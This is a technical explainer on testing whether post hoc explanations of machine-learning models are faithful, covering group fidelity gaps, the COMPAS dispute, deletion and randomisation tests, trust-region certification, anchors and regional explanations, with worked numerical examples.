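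Whichever loss is used, the analyst should list the test inputs with the largest errors, because they may have something in common. A test can also miss rare failures. If the explanation and the model agree on all of 1,000 independent inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 0.3%.

### Groups that the average hides

Suppose an explanation agrees with a loan model for 95% of the applicants in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 45% of everybody else. Its average agreement is

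0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The explanation disagrees with the model about 100 of every 1,000 applicants, and 55 of those 100 are in the smaller group, which has 100 people. It therefore matches the model for 45% of that group, less often than a coin toss would for a yes-or-no decision. An average agreement of 90% could even mean that the explanation is wrong about everyone in a tenth of the population and right about everyone else.

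Balagopalan and colleagues use two measures to detect this. The maximum gap from the average is the overall fidelity minus the lowest fidelity for any group, which is 45 points in the loan example. The mean gap among groups is the average absolute difference in fidelity across all pairs of groups. The loan example has only one pair, with a difference of 50 points.

The paper applied both measures to four datasets, with a neural network or a logistic regression as the model. The explanations were LIME, SHAP, a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The table gives the gaps in agreement, in percentage points, for two of the explanations of the neural networks.

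| What the network predicts | Groups compared | LIME: gap from average | LIME: gap among groups | Tree: gap from average | Tree: gap among groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

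Overall agreement for the local explanations was above 85% throughout, so none of them would have looked bad on average. The gaps were large on two datasets and small on the other two. The bar exam gap may be exaggerated, because the test set had about 2,000 people in five groups, some probably small, and picking the worst of several noisy figures tends to inflate the gap. But the gap was 21.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 over five repetitions, so noise is unlikely to account for most of it.

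The group with the worse explanations is sometimes the majority, and an auditor who checks only minorities would then miss the problem. When there are only two groups, the worse-served group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population. In the income data, LIME's gap from the average is 6.9 points, about a third of the 20.6-point gap between the groups, so the worse-served group, men, makes up about two thirds of the records.

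In the intensive-care data, local explanations with fewer features had larger gaps in fidelity between groups, and SHAP lost its perfect score when it had to leave features out. Using simulated data, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* that these gaps grew when groups differed more in their features or in how those features related to the outcome, and when the data left out relevant variables. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models.

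Attempts to remove the gaps have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME with extra weight on the inputs it had got wrong, which reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. They also equalized group sizes in the data used to fit the decision trees, but this mostly didn't help, and it made the gap much larger for the logistic regression on intensive-care data. A gap of zero can be meaningless. When they restricted the bar exam data to features that carried no information about race, every model gave everybody the same prediction, and every explanation matched it.

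### Perfect agreement with the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect fidelity, for every person and every group, can coexist with a false account of which features the model uses. Let x1 be a feature that a decision-maker may use and x2 one that the law prohibits. Suppose x1 follows a normal distribution centred on 0 and x2 always equals x1. The model and the explanation are

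f = 1 if x2 ≥ 0, otherwise 0,

g = 1 if x1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

Because x1 and x2 are equal in every record, both rules give the same answer every time, so the loss is 0 and fidelity is 100%. Yet the model uses only the prohibited feature, while the explanation mentions only the permitted one.

Neither a larger test set nor a breakdown by group can reveal the difference, because the two features have the same value in every real record. An analyst with access to the model can submit an artificial input such as (1, −1), for which the model returns 0 and the explanation returns 1. The formulas x1 and 6 · x1 − 5 · x2 posed the same difficulty.

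Two features are rarely equal in every record, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version for imperfect correlation. Let f+ be the best model that avoids the prohibited features, and suppose it disagrees with f on a share r of people. Let e be the disagreement rate between f and its best explanation of any kind. Finally, let a be the extra disagreement that results from keeping prohibited features out of an explanation of f+, which should be small because f+ doesn't use them. The disagreement between f and the best explanation without prohibited features is then at most

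e + 2r + a.

The proof uses the fact that if two rules disagree about a person, a third rule must disagree with at least one of them. The best explanation of f therefore disagrees with f+ on at most e + r of the people. Excluding the prohibited features adds at most a to this disagreement, and comparing the explanation with f instead of f+ adds at most another r. If e is 2%, r is 3% and a is 1%, some explanation that omits the prohibited features must have at least 91% fidelity.

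They also built such explanations from the records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. Their model was a set of rules that they designed to use race and gender. An explanation that included both features agreed with the model on 98.9% of held-out cases, and one that omitted both agreed on 98.2%. In a later trial, whether most law students trusted the model depended on which explanation they saw, yet few analysts would see a warning in a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

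### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a defendant received a medium or high score instead of a low one, using race, gender, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant later reoffended. With the other variables held fixed, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score.

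Rudin treats this regression as a linear explanation of COMPAS and argues that ProPublica should not have inferred from it that COMPAS uses race. In her view, COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If a formula misrepresents how the score varies with age, its race term can absorb some of the error.

A small example shows how. Suppose a secret score depends only on age, and is 9 at age 20 and 3 at both 30 and 40. Group A consists of equal numbers of people aged 20 and 40, and everybody in group B is 30. The linear formula

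15 − 0.3 × age, minus 3 for members of group B

reproduces every score exactly. It gives 9 and 3 for the two ages in group A and 3 for group B. An analyst who reads the formula as an account of the score would conclude that it favours group B by 3 points at any given age, although the score never uses the group. The mistake would show only on people whom the data lack, such as a 30-year-old in group A or a 20-year-old in group B. Other age patterns would make the same kind of formula hide a real dependence on the group.

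ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three age bands, which was less crude than fitting a straight line in age. But it treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age, so differences within a band could still affect the race term. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker found that COMPAS scores fell steeply with age among young defendants and more slowly afterwards. Once they allowed for this curve and for criminal history, adding race did little to improve their predictions of the score. They did not have most of the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, so their analysis weakens the evidence that COMPAS uses race but cannot prove that it doesn't.

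ProPublica itself reported that race was not among the 137 questions COMPAS bases its scores on. The regression also included later reoffending, which nobody could know when the score was calculated. The regression is therefore more naturally read as a test of whether similar defendants received unequal scores than as an attempt to reconstruct the formula. Rudin's point about age still matters on that reading, because poor control for age means the defendants compared were not so similar.

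ProPublica had answered earlier critics in July 2016, two years before Rudin's paper. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had argued that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both races, since about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that label reoffended. ProPublica replied that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received the higher-risk label. Those percentages do not come from a regression, so the objection about age does not apply to them. Both sides could be right about their own figures. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review this literature and note that a score cannot satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when groups reoffend at different rates.

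The dispute confuses a question about outcomes with a question about inputs. A surrogate can help with the question about outcomes, but only if its errors do not distort the comparison between groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a surrogate wrongly rejects 5% of group A and wrongly approves 5% of group B. The surrogate agrees with the model for 95% of each group, but it approves 55% of group A and 45% of group B, which halves the disparity from 20 percentage points to 10.

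Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the disparity in the surrogate's outputs minus the disparity in the model's outputs equals the difference between the two groups' mean signed errors. In the example this is −5 − 5 = −10 points. A surrogate therefore has the same disparity as the model if its mean signed error is the same in both groups, even if it makes many individual mistakes. But an auditor needs the model's outputs to check this, and can calculate the disparity from them without a surrogate.

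A surrogate's agreement with the model on existing records cannot show whether the model uses race as an input. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair, because fair reasoning depends on what would happen if a protected attribute changed. Observed data alone cannot establish that without causal assumptions. Their argument is convincing for a surrogate fitted to records, but less so for the narrow question of whether a formula uses a particular input. An auditor who can run the model can change that input, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes. This test does not reveal permitted variables that act as proxies for race, and nobody outside the company could run it on COMPAS.

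### Testing whether the explanation names what the model uses

Deletion tests apply the same idea to a list of important features. For text, two common scores use the words that the explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's probability for its prediction when the analyst deletes those words. Sufficiency is the fall when the analyst keeps only those words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

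These scores are easy to compute but harder to interpret. A sentence without its main words is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's probability may fall only because the sentence is odd. Deletion tests can also miss redundant features. If a model raises an alarm when either of two sensors reads high, and both do, deleting either reading changes nothing, so the test would suggest that neither matters. Some researchers retrain the model without the deleted features so that the shortened inputs no longer look strange, but this produces a different model. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, a model retrained without x2 would switch to x1 and perform just as well, although the original depended entirely on x2.

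"Soft" versions of the two scores weaken each word's numerical representation according to its importance instead of deleting whole words. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of score to compare explanations for male and female inputs, testing six attribution methods on five language models. On criminal-justice records converted to text, the ordinary scores differed significantly between the genders in 63% of runs, and the soft scores in fewer than 40%. On sentences about gender stereotypes, the figures were 71.5% and fewer than 20%. On a third collection of sentences, where the task was to identify gender, the soft scores differed in more than 95% of runs.

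Whether an auditor finds a gender gap can therefore depend on the choice between deleting and weakening words. A statistically significant gap is also not necessarily large, and Dhaini and colleagues counted even a fifth of a standard deviation as a considerable effect. Still, they found such gaps in models they trained from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs of sentences, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause.

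Randomisation tests change the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network has learned. Plain gradient maps changed as expected, but guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, still produced similar maps after the upper layers were randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a classifier.

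Critics have questioned both failing and passing results on this test. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the results came from the choice of images. If the relevant object is also the most prominent thing in the picture, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain strong after the upper layers are randomized, so even a faithful map should change only to a limited extent. They also found that uninformative, noisy maps easily achieve high scores. The test can therefore raise serious doubt about a method, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is right.

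An analyst can test an explanation against a known answer by planting a cue in the training data, such as a rare word that always accompanies one label. After training a model on this data, the analyst confirms that the model relies on the cue, for example by inserting the word into new texts and checking that the prediction flips. The analyst then checks whether the explanation ranks the word among the most important. Bastings and colleagues followed this procedure in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022) and found that some popular methods missed even simple cues. The best method varied with the model and the type of cue.

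In a related test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues had trained classifiers that could use no more than ten words for any text, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered. The correct explanation is also known for Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model, because its rules visibly include race and gender, and the explanation with 98.2% fidelity would fail a planted-cue test.

The main weakness of planted cues is that they are simpler than most of what a model learns. A method that finds one decisive word may still misdescribe a prediction that depends on the combined effect of fifty words. The test is most useful for ruling methods out, especially if the planted cue resembles the fault the analyst is worried about, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

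### When reasonable tests disagree

Even carefully executed tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with a model of four features, each either present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers the output by 12, removing only feature 2 lowers it by 3, removing only feature 3 lowers it by 2, and removing only feature 4 lowers it by 1. With only features 1 and 2 present, the output is 1. With only 2 and 3 it is 7, with only 3 and 4 it is 6, and with only 1 and 4 it is 5.

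The paper compares three explanations of the output of 20. It scores the top two features of each by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using outputs instead of probabilities. A third criterion, infidelity, is the average squared difference between a feature's attribution and the fall in output when that feature alone is removed. (In general, infidelity can use any chosen set of changes to the input.)

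| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 equal the effects of removing each feature individually, so their infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 preserve little of the output without the other two, and this explanation comes last on both of the other criteria. Keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves the most output, and removing features 3 and 4 together reduces it the most. The scores differ because the features interact and each criterion tests a different statement about the model, not because of measurement error.

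*Navigating Disagreement* concludes that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims. A list of numbers may predict what happens when single features change, or it may identify the features that could support the output on their own. The analyst should decide which of these the reader will rely on before looking at any scores. Otherwise the analyst can too easily choose a test that the preferred explanation passes.

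American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for their rejection. The paper examines a procedure, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that lists the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the record. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries even though the joint effect is larger than either.

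Those two factors have the largest shares of the score, so the notice would pass a test based on shares. It would fail a test based on changing one factor at a time, because correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. One of the law's purposes is to help applicants find such errors, so the second test is more suitable here. It fails in other cases, such as when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both. Changing one factor then leaves the penalty in place, so the test shows no effect for either.

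## Finding the region where an explanation holds

A lender may know that an explanation of one applicant's risk score matched the model on the inputs tested, but not whether it will still apply if her income rises. That depends on how far from her case the explanation stays accurate. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, treat this as a search problem. Given a model f, an explanation g of the case x0 and a fidelity threshold θ, they look for the largest box around x0 in which

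1 − |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ θ for every input x.

This box is the explanation's trust region. Its half-width w is the most that each feature may rise or fall when all of them can change at once. The analyst doesn't need to see inside the model, only to submit inputs and read the outputs (each submission is a query).

For the product score at (2, 1), a threshold of 0.75 means a tolerated error of 0.25. The local linear explanation's error is the product of the changes in the two features, so the largest error in a box of half-width w is w × w, at the corners. The true half-width is therefore 0.5, and the trust region runs from 1.5 to 2.5 in x1 and from 0.5 to 1.5 in x2. With a real black-box model, the analyst has no error formula to solve and can't check the infinitely many inputs in a box, so they have to search by sampling.

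### Growing and shrinking the box

Dhurandhar and colleagues' algorithm, Ecertify, tries a sequence of boxes (up to ten in their experiments). If it finds no input in a box with fidelity below θ, it accepts the box and tries a larger one, usually twice as wide. If it finds such an input, it caps the half-width and next tries the midpoint between the last accepted half-width and the cap. It doesn't search an accepted box again, so all new queries go to the shell between that box and the larger one.

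Suppose the search for the product score starts with a half-width of 0.4. That box contains no violations, so the algorithm accepts it and tries 0.8. A query at (2.7, 1.6) then returns 4.32 from the model and 3.9 from the explanation, an error of 0.42. This point differs from the case by 0.7 and 0.6, and Ecertify caps the half-width at the smaller difference. It next tries 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6, which passes, and then 0.55, which is slightly too large. About 9% of the new shell violates the limit, so 50 random queries there would miss every violation only 0.8% of the time.

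The cap is lower than necessary, since any half-width below 0.7 would have excluded the input (2.7, 1.6). This can make the result less accurate. If the violating input had changes of 0.7 and 0.42, the cap would have been 0.42, and the search could not have reached the correct answer of 0.5.

Each box has a query budget, and Ecertify can spend it in three ways. With a budget of 1,000 they work as follows:

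- Uniform sampling draws all 1,000 inputs at random from the shell.
- Uniform incremental sampling works in rounds of about 100 queries. In each round it picks some centres at random and queries a small cloud of inputs around each. The number of centres doubles each round, from 2 centres with 50 queries each to 4 centres with 25 each, and so on.
- Adaptive incremental sampling also picks random centres but repeatedly drops the less promising half. With eight centres, it queries 4 inputs around each, keeps the four centres where it found the lowest fidelity, queries 8 more around each of those, keeps two and queries 16 more around each.

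The adaptive strategy suits models whose violations lie close together, like those in the corners of the product score's box. It has no such advantage when the only violation is a small pocket surrounded by high-fidelity inputs.

### How much a certificate proves

Suppose the analyst tests a single box around (2, 1) with 50 random queries spread over the whole box. The table shows how often a box that is too large would pass.

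| Half-width | Largest error | Share of the box in violation | Chance that 50 queries miss every violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.08% | 96% |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.6% | 45% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 14.6% | 0.04% |

A certificate of this kind is therefore probabilistic. It usually rules out boxes that are much too large but rarely those that are only slightly too large. For example, a box with a half-width of 0.51 will usually pass, but the explanation's error inside it is at most 0.26, so the mistake does little harm.

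Dhurandhar and colleagues' bound has the same form. For uniform sampling with Q queries, the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum with probability at least

1 − exp(−Q · F),

where F is the share of the searched region whose fidelity is no more than ε above the minimum. In the box of half-width 0.6, the lowest fidelity is 0.64. If ε is 0.11, F is the 5.2% of the box in violation, and 50 queries give a probability of at least 92.7%. (The exact figure is 93.2%.) For the incremental strategies, F is the share of low-fidelity inputs in the cloud around the best centre, and Q is replaced by the number of queries spent there, so a lucky centre improves the bound a lot.

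Greater precision requires many queries. Only 0.04% of the same box has a fidelity within 0.01 of the minimum, so by this bound an analyst would need about 7,700 uniform queries to get that close with 95% probability, even though the box has only two features.

F is also unknown in practice. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities that the search has already seen, using either the lowest of them or the threshold θ in place of the true minimum. This is partly circular, because if the search missed a rare pocket of violations, the sample won't include it and the estimate will be too optimistic. With 1,000 queries, they estimate the probability of being within 0.01 of the minimum at 98% or more, even for 10,000 features. A second method, which uses the gap between the two lowest fidelities found, gave much lower probabilities. For 10,000 features and 10,000 queries, it gave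 7% for uniform sampling and 52% for a version of the incremental strategy. They attribute the difference to the second method's simpler formula, but an analyst who reports only the first estimate leaves out the less favorable one.

### Results on synthetic and real models

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tested Ecertify on a synthetic model for which they knew the correct half-width. Near the case, the model's output rises by 1 per unit of each feature, while the explanation's output rises by 0.75. With d features and a threshold of 0.75, the correct half-width is 1/d. They compared their strategies with ZO+, an adapted optimization toolbox that also uses only queries. The table lists budgets per box.

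| Features | Correct half-width | Uniform, 10 queries | Uniform, 10,000 queries | Adaptive, 10,000 queries | Time, adaptive | Time, ZO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 s | 15 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 s | 56 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 5 s | 289 s |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000063 | 0.000089 | 0.000094 | 88 s | 4,385 s |

The speed is impressive, but the accuracy looks implausibly high. Ten random queries in 10,000 dimensions should not come within a factor of two of the right answer. The explanation's error in this test is a quarter of the absolute value of the sum of all the changes, and random changes mostly cancel. In a box ten times too wide, a typical sum would be about 0.06, but only a sum above 1 counts as a violation, so uniform sampling would practically never find one.

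The cautious cap probably explains the result. If the search starts with a half-width of 1, it finds a violation immediately and lowers the cap to the smallest change in that input. The smallest of 10,000 random changes between 0 and 1 is on average about 1/10,000, which happens to be the correct half-width. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried setting the cap to the largest or the average change, and both overestimated the half-width when there were many features. On a model with a different correct half-width, the cautious cap might be far too strict.

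The real models were boosted decision trees for the credit dataset HELOC (23 features) and a heart-rhythm dataset (195 features), and neural networks for two image collections. Nobody knows the correct half-widths for these models. In most cases the three strategies and ZO+ converged to roughly the same value. This agreement is reassuring, but the methods all rely on sampling, so they can all miss the same violation.

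The regions for LIME were typically much wider than those for SHAP. The product score shows how this can happen. SHAP's attributions of 1 and 1, measured from (0, 0), correspond to the formula 0.5 · x1 + x2. This is exact at (2, 1), but its slopes are wrong, and its error exceeds 0.25 in any box with a half-width above about 0.15. The linear explanation with the correct slopes stays within that error up to a half-width of 0.5. A wider region doesn't always mean a better explanation, and LIME didn't always have the wider one. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the case itself, so it had no trust region, whereas SHAP did.

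Dhurandhar and colleagues also propose reusing an explanation for everyone inside its region. On HELOC, this saved about 80% of the queries that LIME would have needed. But they counted an applicant as covered even if only the top 60% of her features, as ranked by LIME, lay inside the box. When they required 80%, the boxes covered almost no other applicants. The certificate is not evidence for this reuse, but the reuse may be reasonable because the measured fidelity of the reused explanations averaged above the threshold.

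### Anchors

An explanation can be combined with its region as a box with a linear formula inside, or as an if-then rule whose conditions define the region. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call a rule an anchor if the case being explained satisfies all its conditions and the model almost always gives the same output for other inputs that satisfy them. For a classifier that labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor was the pair of words "not" and "bad". For a model of loan defaults, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which led the model to predict a bad loan.

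Each rule has two scores. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same output as in the case being explained. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The search looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that, with high probability, have a precision of at least τ, usually 95%.

Suppose a model flags every case with a product score of at least 1, and inputs are spread evenly over x1 from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 3. The model flags the case (2, 1). Three candidate rules compare as follows.

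| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 1.5 | 86.9% | 62.5% |
| x1 ≥ 1.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5 | 99.4% | 52.1% |
| x1 ≥ 1.5 and x2 ≥ 0.75 | 100% | 46.9% |

With a precision threshold of 95%, the middle rule is the best choice because it has the highest coverage of the rules that pass. Its rare failures all occur where x1 is below 2 and x2 is below 0.67, so the rule is much less reliable for applicants in that region than it is overall.

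The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so a search cannot list them all. Ribeiro and colleagues start with an empty rule, which covers every input, and add one condition at a time. At each step, the algorithm looks for the condition that gives the highest precision, which it estimates by sampling inputs that satisfy each candidate rule and querying the model. To save queries, it concentrates on the candidate with the highest estimated precision and whichever other candidate has the highest upper confidence limit. It samples both until the first candidate's lower confidence limit exceeds the second's upper limit, to within a small tolerance. It then keeps sampling the first candidate until the confidence limits show whether its precision is above or below τ. If it is below, the algorithm adds another condition. A fuller version keeps several candidates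 at each step, so that one poor early choice doesn't determine the final rule.

This procedure favours short rules, which usually have high coverage, but doesn't maximise coverage directly. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software for text likewise minimises the number of words in the anchor, because measuring coverage can be computationally demanding or impossible without a collection of texts. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

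Precision depends on how the software generates the inputs it tests. In the example above, the rule x1 ≥ 1.5 has a precision of 86.9% if x2 is spread evenly from 0 to 3, but 100% in a population where x2 is never below 1. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the words outside the anchor with similar words of the same grammatical type. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes a version that replaces them with the placeholder "UNK". A precision of 95% in that version would apply to sentences full of placeholders, which nobody writes. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the anchored parts of the picture and laid another image over the rest, and they admit that the resulting images were quite unrealistic.

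An anchor can also cover too few inputs to be useful. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns that a search may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is too strict. It also warns that anchors require continuous features to be divided into bands, which creates arbitrary thresholds. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared anchors with its own rules on several datasets. Anchors had relatively high coverage for single decision trees and random forests but not for LightGBM, a more complex ensemble. The paper's own rules covered more inputs for LightGBM on every dataset that could be run, but their precision was mostly between 80% and 90%, usually lower than that of anchors.

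### What happens outside the rule

An input outside an anchor can still get the same output, though readers may assume otherwise. In the product example, the winning rule covers 52.1% of inputs and is sufficient for a flag, but it is far from necessary because the model also flags 40% of the inputs outside the rule.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, search for regions that are both. Their method, SNRE, learns a region A of inputs and a range B of outputs together, and tries to maximise

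P(output in B, for inputs in A) × P(output outside B, for inputs outside A).

The winning anchor would score 0.994 × 0.60, or about 0.60. On test data, SNRE's regions scored from 0.75 on a German credit dataset to 0.99 on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, higher than all 17 methods it was compared with. The comparison favours SNRE because, unlike the rule learners, it was built to maximise this score.

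SNRE's regions have curved boundaries, defined by a quadratic formula, instead of the straight sides of a box. Chen and colleagues found that boxes, spheres and flat boundaries fitted less well. Shape matters for the product score, for example, because its linear explanation is within 0.25 of the model in a cross-shaped region with long arms. That region covers about 29% of the full input range, but the trust region covers only 8%. Curved boundaries are harder to read, though, and few applicants could tell from the formula whether they are inside one. With ten features, a quadratic formula can have 66 coefficients, while a box needs 20 limits.

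### Splitting the input space

An analyst can also divide all the inputs into regions and describe the model separately in each. MUSE, which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues presented in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019), does this with two levels of rules. The outer rules define groups, such as applicants under 30 with no mortgage, and the inner rules describe what the model predicts within each group. The method searches for a short set of rules that agrees with the model and has few overlaps and contradictions. Users can choose the features that define the groups, so a doctor could ask for separate descriptions of the model's predictions for smokers and for non-smokers.

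MUSE measures agreement with the model's outputs, so it has the same weakness as other surrogates. Lakkaraju and Bastani later built on it to produce their misleading explanations of the bail model.

A partial dependence plot averages over all cases, which can hide large differences between them. Regional effect methods reduce this problem by splitting the data on another feature, chosen so that the individual curves lie closer to their group's average. In the product score, raising x1 by one unit raises the output by x2. If x2 is spread evenly from 0 to 3, the average effect is 1.5, and individual effects differ from it by up to 1.5. Splitting the data at x2 = 1.5 gives two groups with average effects of 0.75 and 2.25, and individual effects then differ from their group's average by at most 0.75. In the bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues found a split between working days and other days,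 which is a more natural example because most people already understand the two groups.

Every additional region needs its own test. If an analyst has 800 fresh inputs and eight regions, each region gets an average of 100. With 100 inputs, Rudin and Carlson's bound gives a margin of about 12 percentage points. Small regions may get only a handful of inputs.

### Trading simplicity, fidelity and coverage

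Each of these methods balances how simple the explanation is, how closely it follows the model and how many inputs it covers. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, argue that analysts should study this balance instead of assuming that one neighbourhood is right. They trained a neural network on a half-moons dataset and fitted simple surrogates inside circles of different sizes around one case. Agreement with the network generally fell as the circle grew. The coefficient of the first feature was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones, a change that an explanation reporting only one radius would not have shown.

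To see how much of the variation was sampling noise, Poyiadzi and colleagues refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius, using 200 points each time. An analyst can plot the coefficients against the radius and look for a range over which they barely change. Where they do change, the analyst should report the radius with the explanation.

For the product score, the balance can be written down exactly. The best linear formula on a rectangle with sides a and b has a largest error of a · b / 4. If an analyst uses n linear formulas, each on its own rectangle, and tolerates an error of e, the total area covered is therefore at most

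4 · n · e.

The full range of inputs, with x1 from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 3, has an area of 12. The options include:

| Number of formulas | Tolerated error | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 of 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 of 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 of 12 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 |

An analyst can use one simple formula that is accurate on a twelfth of the inputs, or one that covers all of them but may be off by 3. Accuracy everywhere takes twelve formulas. This limit applies to every method that uses linear formulas on rectangles. A different kind of formula, such as x1 · x2 itself, can avoid it.

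The best option depends on the user. Someone explaining a single rejection may need an explanation that holds only in a small region, while a regulator reviewing the whole model needs high coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of the anchors method, uses the length of a rule to measure the reader's effort and looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest setting the most important requirements first, then reporting how well an explanation can meet the others. They also point out that a simple, accurate explanation is probably not much use if it holds only in a tiny region.

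### Regions that are too small, unrealistic or out of date

A box can contain impossible inputs, such as an applicant with more overdue accounts than total accounts. If the explanation fails only on those inputs, the search shrinks the region unnecessarily. Suppose that, among real applicants, x2 always rises by a quarter of a unit when x1 rises by one. The linear explanation of the product score is then within 0.25 of the score for every real applicant with x1 between 1 and 3. Ecertify would still stop at a range of 1.5 to 2.5, because the explanation fails in corners that contain no applicants. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching in a compressed representation of the data, such as one learned by an autoencoder (a network trained to compress inputs and reconstruct them), which would exclude many unrealistic combinations. The resulting region would be harder to describe, because its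 limits would apply to the compressed representation instead of to income or debt.

The box also allows the same change in every feature, so its shape depends on the units. A half-width of 0.5 might mean fifty cents of income and six months of age. Putting all features on a common scale helps, but the analyst still has to decide what change in one feature is equivalent to a given change in another. For the product score, a box that allows a change of 1 in x1 and 0.25 in x2 is as valid as one that allows 0.5 in both, and has the same area. The first box is more useful to an applicant who can change only x1. Categories such as marital status need separate treatment because they have no intermediate values.

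These problems get worse with more features. If the 23 features in HELOC were independent and evenly spread, a box spanning half the range of each would contain one applicant in 8.4 million. Real features are correlated, so the true figure would be less extreme, but the dataset has fewer than 7,000 training examples. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports an earlier theoretical result that typical local explanations are accurate only in extremely small regions, whose size can shrink exponentially with the number of features.

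This creates a particular difficulty for outside auditors. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers an auditor who checks each explanation against other data points in its region. The number of data points needed depends mainly on how much of the data each region contains, so an auditor may find that most regions contain nobody but the person whose prediction is being explained. An auditor who can query the model can generate as many inputs as necessary, but then has to make sure they are realistic. (If the auditor knows a limit on how sharply the model can curve, some regions can be calculated without any queries.)

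Some recent certificates cover a different property, stability. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) guarantees, pixel by pixel, that an image explanation will not change when the input changes slightly. This helps against noise and manipulation, but an explanation can be stable and still wrong, as a map that highlighted the same corner of every image would be.

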